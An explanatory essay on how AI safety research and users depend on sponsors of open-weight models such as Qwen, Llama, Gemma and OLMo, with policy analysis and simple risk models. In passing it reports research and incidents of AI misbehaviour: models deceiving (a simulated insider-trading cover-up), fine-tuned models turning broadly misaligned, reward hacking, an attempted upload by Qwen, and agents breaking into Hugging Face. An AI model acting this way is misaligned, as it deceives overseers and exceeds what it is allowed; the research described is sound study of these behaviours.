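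Software updates fail too, as the years of unrepaired flaws in OpenOffice show. Sponsors of open-weight models release new versions so often that many users will replace a faulty model within months. The people most likely to keep it are those who have fine-tuned it for a special purpose and are happy with the result. They are also hard to warn. Alibaba, for example, doesn't know who most of the people fine-tuning Qwen are, and some of their customers may not know that the product contains Qwen.

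## How much independent safety research depends on sponsors' models

Cohere noticed Qwen's attempted upload because it was running the model on its own machines, where it could record every command. Universities and non-profit groups also rely on being able to run models this way to study AI. In the essay *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind calls open models "a lifeline for academic research" and asks who will pay to train them. That question also matters to safety researchers who work with Llama or Qwen.

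### What researchers can do with the weights

A paid interface usually takes in text and returns text. A researcher who has the weights can also read the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer produces as the model works on an answer. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, looked for signs of deception in the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results to get a score. They trained it on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested it on more realistic cases, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

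Researchers can also retrain a model to find out what changes its behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, which the researchers retrained through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, and weaker in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Researchers can therefore do this kind of work on a closed model, but OpenAI decides which training data to accept and keeps the retrained weights, so outsiders can't examine what changed inside GPT-4o.

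Finally, open weights let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Only 67% of the retrained Qwen model's answers had been coherent, so it was unclear whether the training had made it malicious or just damaged it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner version of the experiment, using training data such as bad medical advice. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time and still became broadly misaligned. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Anyone can download the same starting weights and repeat this experiment, but researchers can repeat the GPT-4o experiment only while OpenAI offers that version for fine-tuning.

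### Which models safety researchers use

There is no well-known count of the models used in recent papers on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so the evidence is indirect for now. Somebody could produce a count fairly easily by going through a year of conference papers and crediting each derivative model to its base model.

In an October 2026 guest lecture to Harvard's AI safety class, Lambert listed the key open models for research. All seven of his open-weight entries come from two companies. Meta made OPT and three generations of Llama, and Alibaba made Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Ai2, where Lambert used to work, made four of the seven models he lists as fully open. Ai2 built one of those four, Tülu 3, on Meta's Llama 3, so it is less independent than the label suggests.

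Download figures suggest the same for small models, the ones a researcher with a single graphics card can use. Lambert and Brand found that in February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But safety researchers almost certainly account for a tiny part of those downloads, and their preferences may differ from other users'.

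Lambert's list leaves out Google's Gemma, which interpretability researchers use a lot. One reason they use it is Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in 2024. These small networks break a model's activations down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. Training them took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Few universities could pay for that much computing, and the autoencoders don't work on Qwen or Llama, so researchers who want to use them have to study Gemma.

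Outsiders can make such tools for smaller models. *Llama Scope* (2024), by Zhengfu He and colleagues, provides 256 sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. But someone has to repeat the work for each new generation of models, and the sponsor's interest may not last. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, though it still released Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, that December.

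Supplying the tools doesn't seem to have brought Google favourable findings. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler probes at detecting concepts. Two of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

### Random rewards that worked on Qwen

Relying on one sponsor's models can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions, even while the sponsor is still releasing new models. The best-known example comes from research on training models to reason.

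*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Ai2 team behind Tülu 3 coined this name, according to Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. In mathematics, it works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, normally 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training method compares each reward with the average for that problem.
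4. It makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future and the others less likely.

In the version that Shao and colleagues used, the size of the push for attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ the average reward for the problem and σ the standard deviation. If a coin toss decides the rewards, good and bad attempts are equally likely to get a positive push. The pushes should cancel out over time, and the model shouldn't learn anything.

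Shao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

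Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards.

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that only Qwen had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, even when it can't run the code, and it tends to get more problems right when it writes code. Code appeared in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with the useless rewards. They concluded that training had brought out an ability Qwen already had.

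The researchers suspected that random rewards could produce gains because of clipping, a limit in the training method that typically keeps a token's new probability between 80% and 120% of its old one. A token with a probability of 2% can therefore rise to 2.4% at most. For a token with a probability of 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible, so clipping only restricts its decreases. The effects of high and low random rewards then no longer cancel out, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

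### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed memorization as a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. A model that can recite the questions has probably also seen many of the answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition held after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math.

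*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation sets of the MATH dataset are so similar. The paper used other datasets for its experiments, and the researchers compared these with the training sources Alibaba lists to check that Qwen hadn't seen them too. They couldn't search the training data itself because Alibaba hasn't published it.

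Memorised answers and clipping are compatible explanations, because the first is about what training brought out and the second is about how random rewards could bring it out. A third group of researchers disagrees with both. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they calculate that clipping's effect is too small to matter, and they also found gains in models from other families. They think a model's overall strength decides whether random rewards help.

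*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) also found that the effect is not unique to Qwen. When OLMo 2 was trained with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce. Two versions of OLMo 2 also changed by different amounts when trained on identical attempts and rewards, a comparison that was possible because Ai2 publishes checkpoints from different points in a model's training.

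*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Because of contamination, the original MATH-500 gains seem to overstate how much Qwen's reasoning improved, but contamination can't easily explain gains in models that hadn't memorised the test.

### Why one model family is not enough

Training Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards raised its scores by more than 20 points. A researcher who tested a new reward on that model in early 2025 and saw a 20-point gain might therefore have wrongly concluded that the reward was a success. Shao and colleagues advise researchers to check such results on other model families.

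Safety findings can depend on which sponsor's models researchers test. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments on reward hacking, which is when a model earns rewards by exploiting a mistake in the scoring instead of doing the task. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after the researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Researchers who tested only one of these model families might have overestimated or underestimated how readily small models learn to cheat.

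Emergent misalignment appeared in four companies' models, which makes it more likely to be a general property of language models. These results are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because companies train on much of the same public text and sometimes on one another's output. Testing several models also takes more computing, so a student with one graphics card may have to choose between testing one model thoroughly and testing three superficially.

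Even researchers who only use Qwen have a reason to want several sponsors. When a sponsor leaves, researchers lose a comparison that could have shown that a result was specific to one model family.

### How much work could continue

The resilience of a research programme is the share of it that could continue if a sponsor stopped releasing models. For a programme with several parts, it is

R = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

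where w is each part's share of the work and c is the fraction of that part that could continue.

Finished experiments are the least at risk if a sponsor withdraws its models. Researchers can repeat and extend them as long as they have the exact weights, their own code and a licence that lets them keep using the model, so c is close to 1. They need to keep their own copy of the weights in case the sponsor deletes the files.

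Studies of the newest capabilities are the most affected when a sponsor stops releasing models, because the weights researchers already have fall further behind every month. How easily researchers can switch depends on whether another sponsor offers a model that is about as good and fits on their hardware. Groups that need a small model have a harder time finding one. Researchers who switch also have to repeat their earlier measurements on the new model, since the old results may not carry over.

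Anyone can keep fine-tuning an old Qwen model to study how training changes its behaviour. But to connect a model's behaviour with its original training, researchers need the training data or checkpoints. Most sponsors don't release these, and data disclosure has been falling.

This second group of studies depends on fully open models. Yuan He and colleagues studied why a model may accept a fact but reject the same fact stated the other way round. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), they counted how often each name appeared in OLMo's training data. They found that the model did better when the subject of the sentence was common in the data and the object rare than the reverse. The first author told Ai2, for *Open by design* (2026), that OLMo "uniquely enabled" the work because it is fully open.

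Here is how the formula works for an invented lab:

| Part of the programme | Share of the work | c if Alibaba stops | c if Ai2 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending finished experiments on Qwen | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Testing the newest Qwen models | 30% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tracing behaviour to training data, with Olmo | 20% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Resilience | | 0.85 | 0.92 |

If Beijing restricted all Chinese models and c for the second part fell to 0.1, the lab's resilience would be 0.73. These numbers may overstate the lab's resilience because they weight every hour of work equally. New dangerous abilities appear first in the newest models, so the 30% may include the lab's most urgent work. Over time, c would also fall for newer models and training methods.

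### Whether Ai2 is independent

Ai2 doesn't have to sell its models, so it has no commercial reason to close them. But it depends on outside funding, and in 2026 it became clear how much its funders' priorities matter.

| Supporter | Support | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fund for Science and Technology | Main funder | Annual funding for Ai2, changing to grants for particular proposals |
| NVIDIA | $77 million, as part of a five-year project | Open AI models for science |
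| US National Science Foundation | About $75 million for the same project | Open AI models for science |
| Google | About $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits | A climate model |

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014. The Fund for Science and Technology is a $3.1 billion foundation set up under his instructions. In March 2026, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire, citing people familiar with the situation, reported that the Fund was moving to a proposal-based process and was expected to favour practical applications over building open base models. A spokesperson for the Fund said Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the Fund was still developing its strategy. GeekWire also reported that the Fund's chief executive left in May.

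Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced on 12 March that he was leaving. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on very large models and that this was "really hard" for a non-profit. Microsoft hired Farhadi later that month, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two of its leading researchers. One of the researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi, had co-led the OLMo project and was a lead investigator on the NVIDIA and National Science Foundation project. The four were a small share of Ai2's roughly 200 staff, but few people anywhere know how to train a language model from scratch.

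Nathan Lambert, who led much of the work on OLMo's later training stages, left in June. He wrote in his farewell that he had not managed to start another big project of this kind since Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025. He also thought fully open methods for these stages were about as far behind the leading labs' methods as they had ever been. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive in March. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai* still listed him in that role at least five months later.

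Ai2 has continued its work despite all this. Its 2026 programmes were fully funded before Farhadi left, and a new computing cluster for the five-year project came online in May. A member of the original OLMo team returned to lead research, and in the autumn Ai2 advertised for engineers to train its main models (*Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo*). On 30 November it released Olmicro, five small language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They come with code, logs and checkpoints saved throughout training, which makes them useful for studying how behaviour develops.

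The balance of Ai2's work may be shifting, though. Of the nine announcements it made between August and November, six were about science tools, satellite data, climate or robots. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* that Ai2 will use Google's money to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections. That work is useful, but it doesn't help researchers find out where a chatbot learned to deceive.

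Among Ai2's supporters, NVIDIA's influence is the easiest to overlook. It pays for just over half of the five-year project and makes the chips in the new cluster. If its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, it will also own the site that hosts Ai2's models, as well as SmolLM, another fully open family on Lambert's list. Jensen Huang, who had championed open models, resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) expects the company's generous funding for open models to dry up, although its financial interest in them remains. NVIDIA has not announced any cut to Ai2's project, but a decision at the company could now affect Ai2's funding, chips and hosting at the same time.

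Ai2 therefore depends on sponsors too, but researchers would keep more if it stopped than if Alibaba did. Alibaba's users would keep only the finished weights. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model, and when it publishes that work, another group can learn from it without paying to repeat it. However, Lambert admits that the Olmo models were far from the best in performance, even for their size, so they are a poor choice for studying the newest capabilities.

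### Could access to closed models fill the gap?

If the best models are closed, perhaps researchers should ask for better access to them. This argument is strongest for work on new capabilities, because even the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by months. A company can also let outsiders test a model before anyone else uses it, as Meta did when Irregular tested the first Muse Spark.

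Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to go beyond reading a model's text output to examine its internals and fine-tune it, and that companies could allow this without handing over the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, already runs scientists' experiments on the internals of large open-weight models and sends back the results. OpenAI or Anthropic could build something similar for selected researchers.

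But the company would still control the programme. It could turn down a critic's application, restrict what researchers publish or end the programme after a change of management. Automatic safeguards can also get in the way, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack. A student in Nairobi can download Qwen without asking anyone, but would probably be a low priority for access to a secret model.

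Old results would also be harder to check. If the invented lab had done its finished experiments on a closed model and the company then retired that model, c for half of the lab's work would fall from 1 to 0, and its resilience would be only 0.5. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights would let it reopen access later, but it has not promised researchers that it will.

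Neither arrangement is enough for studies of training unless the company also opens its training data. An outsider with perfect access to the activations of GPT-6 or Qwen4 would still have to guess what data the model was trained on. Researchers working inside the company could find out, but other researchers would be unable to check their answer.

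## Whether more sponsors would make open-weight AI safer

Having several sponsors helps researchers because they can compare Qwen with Llama and Gemma and catch mistakes they would miss with Qwen alone. But each new sponsor is one more company that could release a dangerous model.

### The case for more sponsors and the case for fewer

People who want more sponsors can argue as follows:

1. Any sponsor may withdraw, and its users then need another one.
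2. Sponsors have different reasons to stay or leave, so they are unlikely to leave together.
3. Models from different sponsors have different flaws, so one fault doesn't affect every product or mislead every researcher.
4. With more sponsors, more people look for flaws, and somebody repairs what they find.

The first premise has the best support. Meta's retreat would have hurt far more people if Alibaba and DeepSeek had not been releasing models at the time. The third is partly true, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The fourth is mistaken because having more sponsors doesn't necessarily mean having more testers. Thousands of people can examine one popular model, and twenty sponsors might divide those people's attention among more models. Finding a flaw also doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

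The argument for fewer sponsors has four premises too:

1. Testing a sponsor's models, persuading it to take precautions and holding it responsible all take effort, so a government can do them properly for only a few companies.
2. Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the one with the weakest protections.
3. Nobody can recall released weights, so one careless release is enough.
4. The sponsors that remain would be careful, or governments could make them so.

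*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* supports the first premise. It argues that a stable group of large companies is probably easier to regulate and certify, and that victims benefit from having a liable party. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face proposed a settlement worth $100 million. It could hardly have done that if the attacker had been an anonymous person running a downloaded model.

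The second premise matters because protections differ so much between models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) cites a jailbreak test in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American reference models answered 8%.

The fourth premise is doubtful because a smaller group of sponsors could be more careless. Nobody chooses which sponsors leave, and the careful ones may leave first. Meta kept Muse Spark closed for six months after calling it unsuitable for open release, while a less cautious company might have published the weights at once.

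### A small model of the conflict

Suppose that over some fixed period, each of n sponsors makes a dangerous release with probability p and withdraws with probability q. If they all act independently, the chance of at least one dangerous release is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the chance that at least one sponsor remains is

1 − qⁿ

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, this gives:

| Number of sponsors | At least one dangerous release | At least one sponsor remains |
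|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 19% | 91% |
| 4 | 34% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 57% | Over 99.9% |

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real probabilities. But both columns rise with n for any inputs between 0 and 1, so both camps can be right about their own half of the problem. With these inputs, the benefit to supply also levels off much sooner than the danger does. Going from four sponsors to eight adds less than one percentage point to the security of supply but 23 points to the chance of a dangerous release.

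For eight sponsors to be as safe as two, p, each sponsor's chance of a dangerous release, would have to fall from 10% to 2.6%. Scrutiny from competitors could make each company more careful, but that is a large drop to expect from it. Competition could also raise p if companies cut their tests short to release first. If p rose to 15%, the chance of at least one dangerous release among eight sponsors would be 73%.

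Sponsors also aren't equally careful, and the least careful one can account for most of the risk. If seven sponsors each have a 1% chance of making a dangerous release and an eighth has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one dangerous release is 35%. Halving the risk at all seven careful sponsors lowers that to 32%, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to 21%.

The model leaves out how bad each event is. If one company has already released a dangerous model, a second company adds less harm by releasing an equally dangerous one. A remaining sponsor doesn't help users if its models are much worse than the ones they lost.

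### What happens when sponsors act together

If all eight sponsors always made the same choice, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10% and the chance of having any sponsor left would be 70%, just as with a single sponsor. Supply would be much less secure than in the table. Dangerous releases would happen on fewer occasions, but all eight companies would make one each time. The average number of dangerous releases would be 0.8 whether the sponsors made the same choice or chose independently.

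Real sponsors fall somewhere in between. Some companies that look like separate suppliers share a base model. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. If eight companies did the same, counting them as eight sponsors would overstate n in both formulas.

Chinese sponsors also share some of their reasons for releasing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model, and that open weights let other companies do the serving. In an interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said the company also had to be open to enter the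 American market because "people just don't accept your API". If chips became plentiful or foreign customers started to trust Chinese services, the incentive to release weights would weaken for several sponsors at about the same time.

A government can remove all the sponsors in its country at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each government does this, independently of other governments, and that each sponsor still has its own 30% chance of withdrawing:

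| Where the sponsors are | At least one sponsor remains |
|---|---|
| Eight in one country | 90% |
| Two in each of two countries | 97% |
| Four in each of two countries | 99% |

The supply of open-weight models is more secure with four sponsors in two countries than with eight in one. A ninth Chinese sponsor would therefore improve supply security less than one would expect from counting companies, but it would add about as much risk of a dangerous release as a sponsor anywhere else.

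### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that some US officials were again trying to restrict Chinese open models. On 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

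The signatories argue that depending on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", that many teams can find and repair vulnerabilities in open ones, and that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers use. They admit that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

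This is an argument for open models over closed ones, but it only partly supports having more sponsors. If most developers build on Qwen, Alibaba is a single point of failure too, even though anyone can download the weights.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first 25 companies to sign the open-weights letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. OpenAI's signature was surprising because, two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But signing required little, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to release a model.

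Many signatories would profit from more open models. NVIDIA sells chips to the companies that train and run them, and Hugging Face hosts them. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* suggests that NVIDIA also has an interest in there being many sponsors, because no single developer would then be big enough to design its own chips.

Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it earns its money from closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that cheap open models could reduce Anthropic's profits as it prepares to go public. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

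Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also agreed with the signatories that open weights help competition and give customers more control. He proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
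- stopping industrial-scale distillation of closed models;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei wants to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also thinks testing would have to be global, including China, to work. The need for global testing follows from the argument about the least careful sponsor, since a rule that binds only American companies would not change p for anyone else.

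His proposals would still help Anthropic commercially. The first two would weaken Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one. But the signatories' interests are just as obvious, so we can't judge who is right by who profits.

### What Washington considered and decided

The US government had discussed restrictions long before the letter. According to Axios, officials considered several in 2025:

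- adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American users who had no licence;
- publishing a security warning to discourage companies from using Chinese models;
- allowing American companies to host these models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using powers meant to protect supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four, though one measure had come close to adoption. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that a government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration never added it.

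In July 2026, senior officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In early August, the administration finished an AI framework that invites companies to submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models once they are released, and it leaves the question of Chinese models unresolved (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

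As of mid-October, the U.S. government had still not blacklisted any Chinese open-model developer for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that includes limits on what government agencies may buy.

Banning American companies from using Chinese models would have left them without most of the large open models available to them. It would probably have reduced the danger very little because, as Amodei points out, those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

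A foreign government could also break the independence assumption by limiting access to chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Anthropic had made its models harder to distil the month before. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both kinds of pressure as a sudden threat to China's developers. If the rule works, it will slow down several sponsors at once, which could delay dangerous releases as well as useful ones.

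### China's new export controls

Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open (cited in Nusca, 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*; Cheung and Wang). On 16 October, the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export control list.

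Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* ("Commerce Ministry explains revision of catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports"), report how the draft would treat different cases:

| Case | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI-driven generation of malicious code | Banned from export |
| AI-assisted search for software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Releasing restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
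| Technology that is already public | Not covered |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Covered, with an automatic licence in lower-risk cases |
| Foreign access through an API or app | Not covered |

While the ministry works on the final version, companies also have to register before they export the listed technologies. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

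For now, foreign users can keep downloading Chinese models, but the ministry could stop granting the licence automatically. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a sign that Beijing wants people to know it can stop the outflow of models, though it isn't doing so.

Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. At a roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that companies only file paperwork for basic models, pass a security assessment for frontier ones, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed (Cheung and Wang). Webster expects Beijing to step in when it sees security risks that outweigh the benefits of openness and can't be reduced in other ways. Chinese officials may believe that American labs, whose models are about six months ahead, will run into new dangers first. A serious accident in California could then lead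 Beijing to close DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Alibaba's best models in the same month.

### Do new sponsors keep coming?

Some people think competition will keep producing new sponsors whatever any one company does. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes a related argument about restrictions, which is that users who lose one model can turn to another. Its example is Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out on 13 June 2026, the day after a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days.

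Events in 2025 and early 2026 support much of this. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's success with R1 persuaded Zhipu's leaders to open it. Baidu and OpenAI also released open-weight models in 2025. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) concludes that the lead in open models can change hands within one model generation. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, has counted at least five Chinese labs whose open models match or beat the best American one.

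But by that count, the newcomers did little to spread the political risk. Western replacements for Llama 4 took about a year and a half to arrive.

New sponsors also need money. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, which left less for potential sponsors. If Chinese companies rely on distillation as heavily as their American rivals allege, part of the supply of open-weight models also depends on closed labs funding the original research.

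Existing sponsors don't reliably keep releasing their models' weights. In 2026, Alibaba kept the most powerful Qwen3.6 model closed, opened Qwen3.8-Max, and then kept Qwen4-Max closed. Webster thinks business reasons best explain the Qwen3.6 decision. The wave of open releases after R1 seems to have been imitation, so if a few prominent companies made more money by closing their models, others could do the same.

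GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence than its timing suggests. Zhipu can't have trained the model in a day, so users had an alternative because Zhipu was already competing, not because of the order.

People also use the claim to argue that it is pointless for one company to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. R Street Institute reports that within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. This is a warning about how fast capabilities spread. But both teams were skilled, and flaws are easier to find in software already known to contain them. Even if rivals catch up within months, defenders can use those months to repair their systems.

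Competition has therefore been effective at supplying users with another capable model, usually a Chinese one. The record is too short to show that it would still do so if the Chinese government restricted open releases or investors stopped funding developers.

### Whether anyone should release a given capability

Someone can want many sponsors and still want none of them to release a model with a particular capability. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be just as dangerous however many sponsors there were.

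Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree largely about this second question. The signatories expect broad access to help defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might work quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. The answer may differ by field. In cybersecurity, defenders sometimes need open models, as Hugging Face did to analyse the attack on it. A company can also often repair a software flaw in days, much faster than anyone could vaccinate a population.

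Some Chinese scholars have proposed similar limits. Huang Li has proposed a list of models whose weights companies would be barred from publishing, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons (Cheung and Wang). The list would also cover models that can find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This restriction is much harder to justify, because it could rule out most good coding models.

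The number of sponsors still affects how well such a limit would work. Two companies can agree on a limit and check on each other, but with eight companies in several countries, one refusal is enough to make the capability publicly available. The number of sponsors also affects what one company can achieve by withholding its weights. If three rivals have already published equally capable weights, withholding a fourth set protects almost nobody, but the first company to reach a dangerous capability can delay its spread until the others catch up.

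## Ways to reduce dependence on a single sponsor

Users don't have to rely on another company releasing a good model at the right time. Foundations, governments and users themselves can also reduce dependence, though each remedy limits only part of a sponsor's power:

| Remedy | Power over releases | Power over safety norms | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral foundation | Governs shared code, but can't pay for the next model | Can write standard licences and rules | Keeps the software going |
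| Public training programme | Adds another base model, usually a weaker one | Shows that full disclosure is possible | Adds a source that lasts as long as its grants |
| Several corporate funders | Share decisions only if no funder is indispensable | Can agree on common tests | Can replace one small funder, but not the main one |
| Promises and deposits | Give users notice of changes | Can include safety fixes | Preserve materials for a successor |
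| EU law | Can't force a release | Requires some disclosure, and risk tests for the largest models | Doesn't require a sponsor to continue |
| Users' copies and tests | No effect | Let users apply their own standards | Reduce the damage |

### What a foundation can own

A foundation can own a project's trademark, host its code and decide who approves changes. This worked for PyTorch, where chip makers roughly doubled their participation after Meta gave up control. A foundation could hold model weights too, but they become outdated, and it would still need someone to provide the chips, data and researchers to train a successor.

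In 2024 the Linux Foundation took on the Open Model Initiative, which planned a base model for creative work. Its aims included an approved open source licence, competitive quality and respect for artists' complaints about the use of their names (FOSS Force, 2024). Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Adopts OMI to Foster Ethical LLMs* reports that a community-led committee would govern the project and hoped to release an early version that year. It also quotes an analyst who warned that companies had spent billions to reach their current scale. The Initiative doesn't seem to have produced a widely used model.

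The Linux Foundation has had more success with a licence, OpenMDW, which it only has to write once. OpenMDW covers weights, data and code under the same permissive terms. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped create it, according to Open Source For You, and the Linux Foundation announced that NVIDIA would use it for Nemotron and several other model families. But each sponsor still chooses its own terms. Meta released Muse Spark Open under a stricter licence of its own five months after OpenMDW 1.1 came out.

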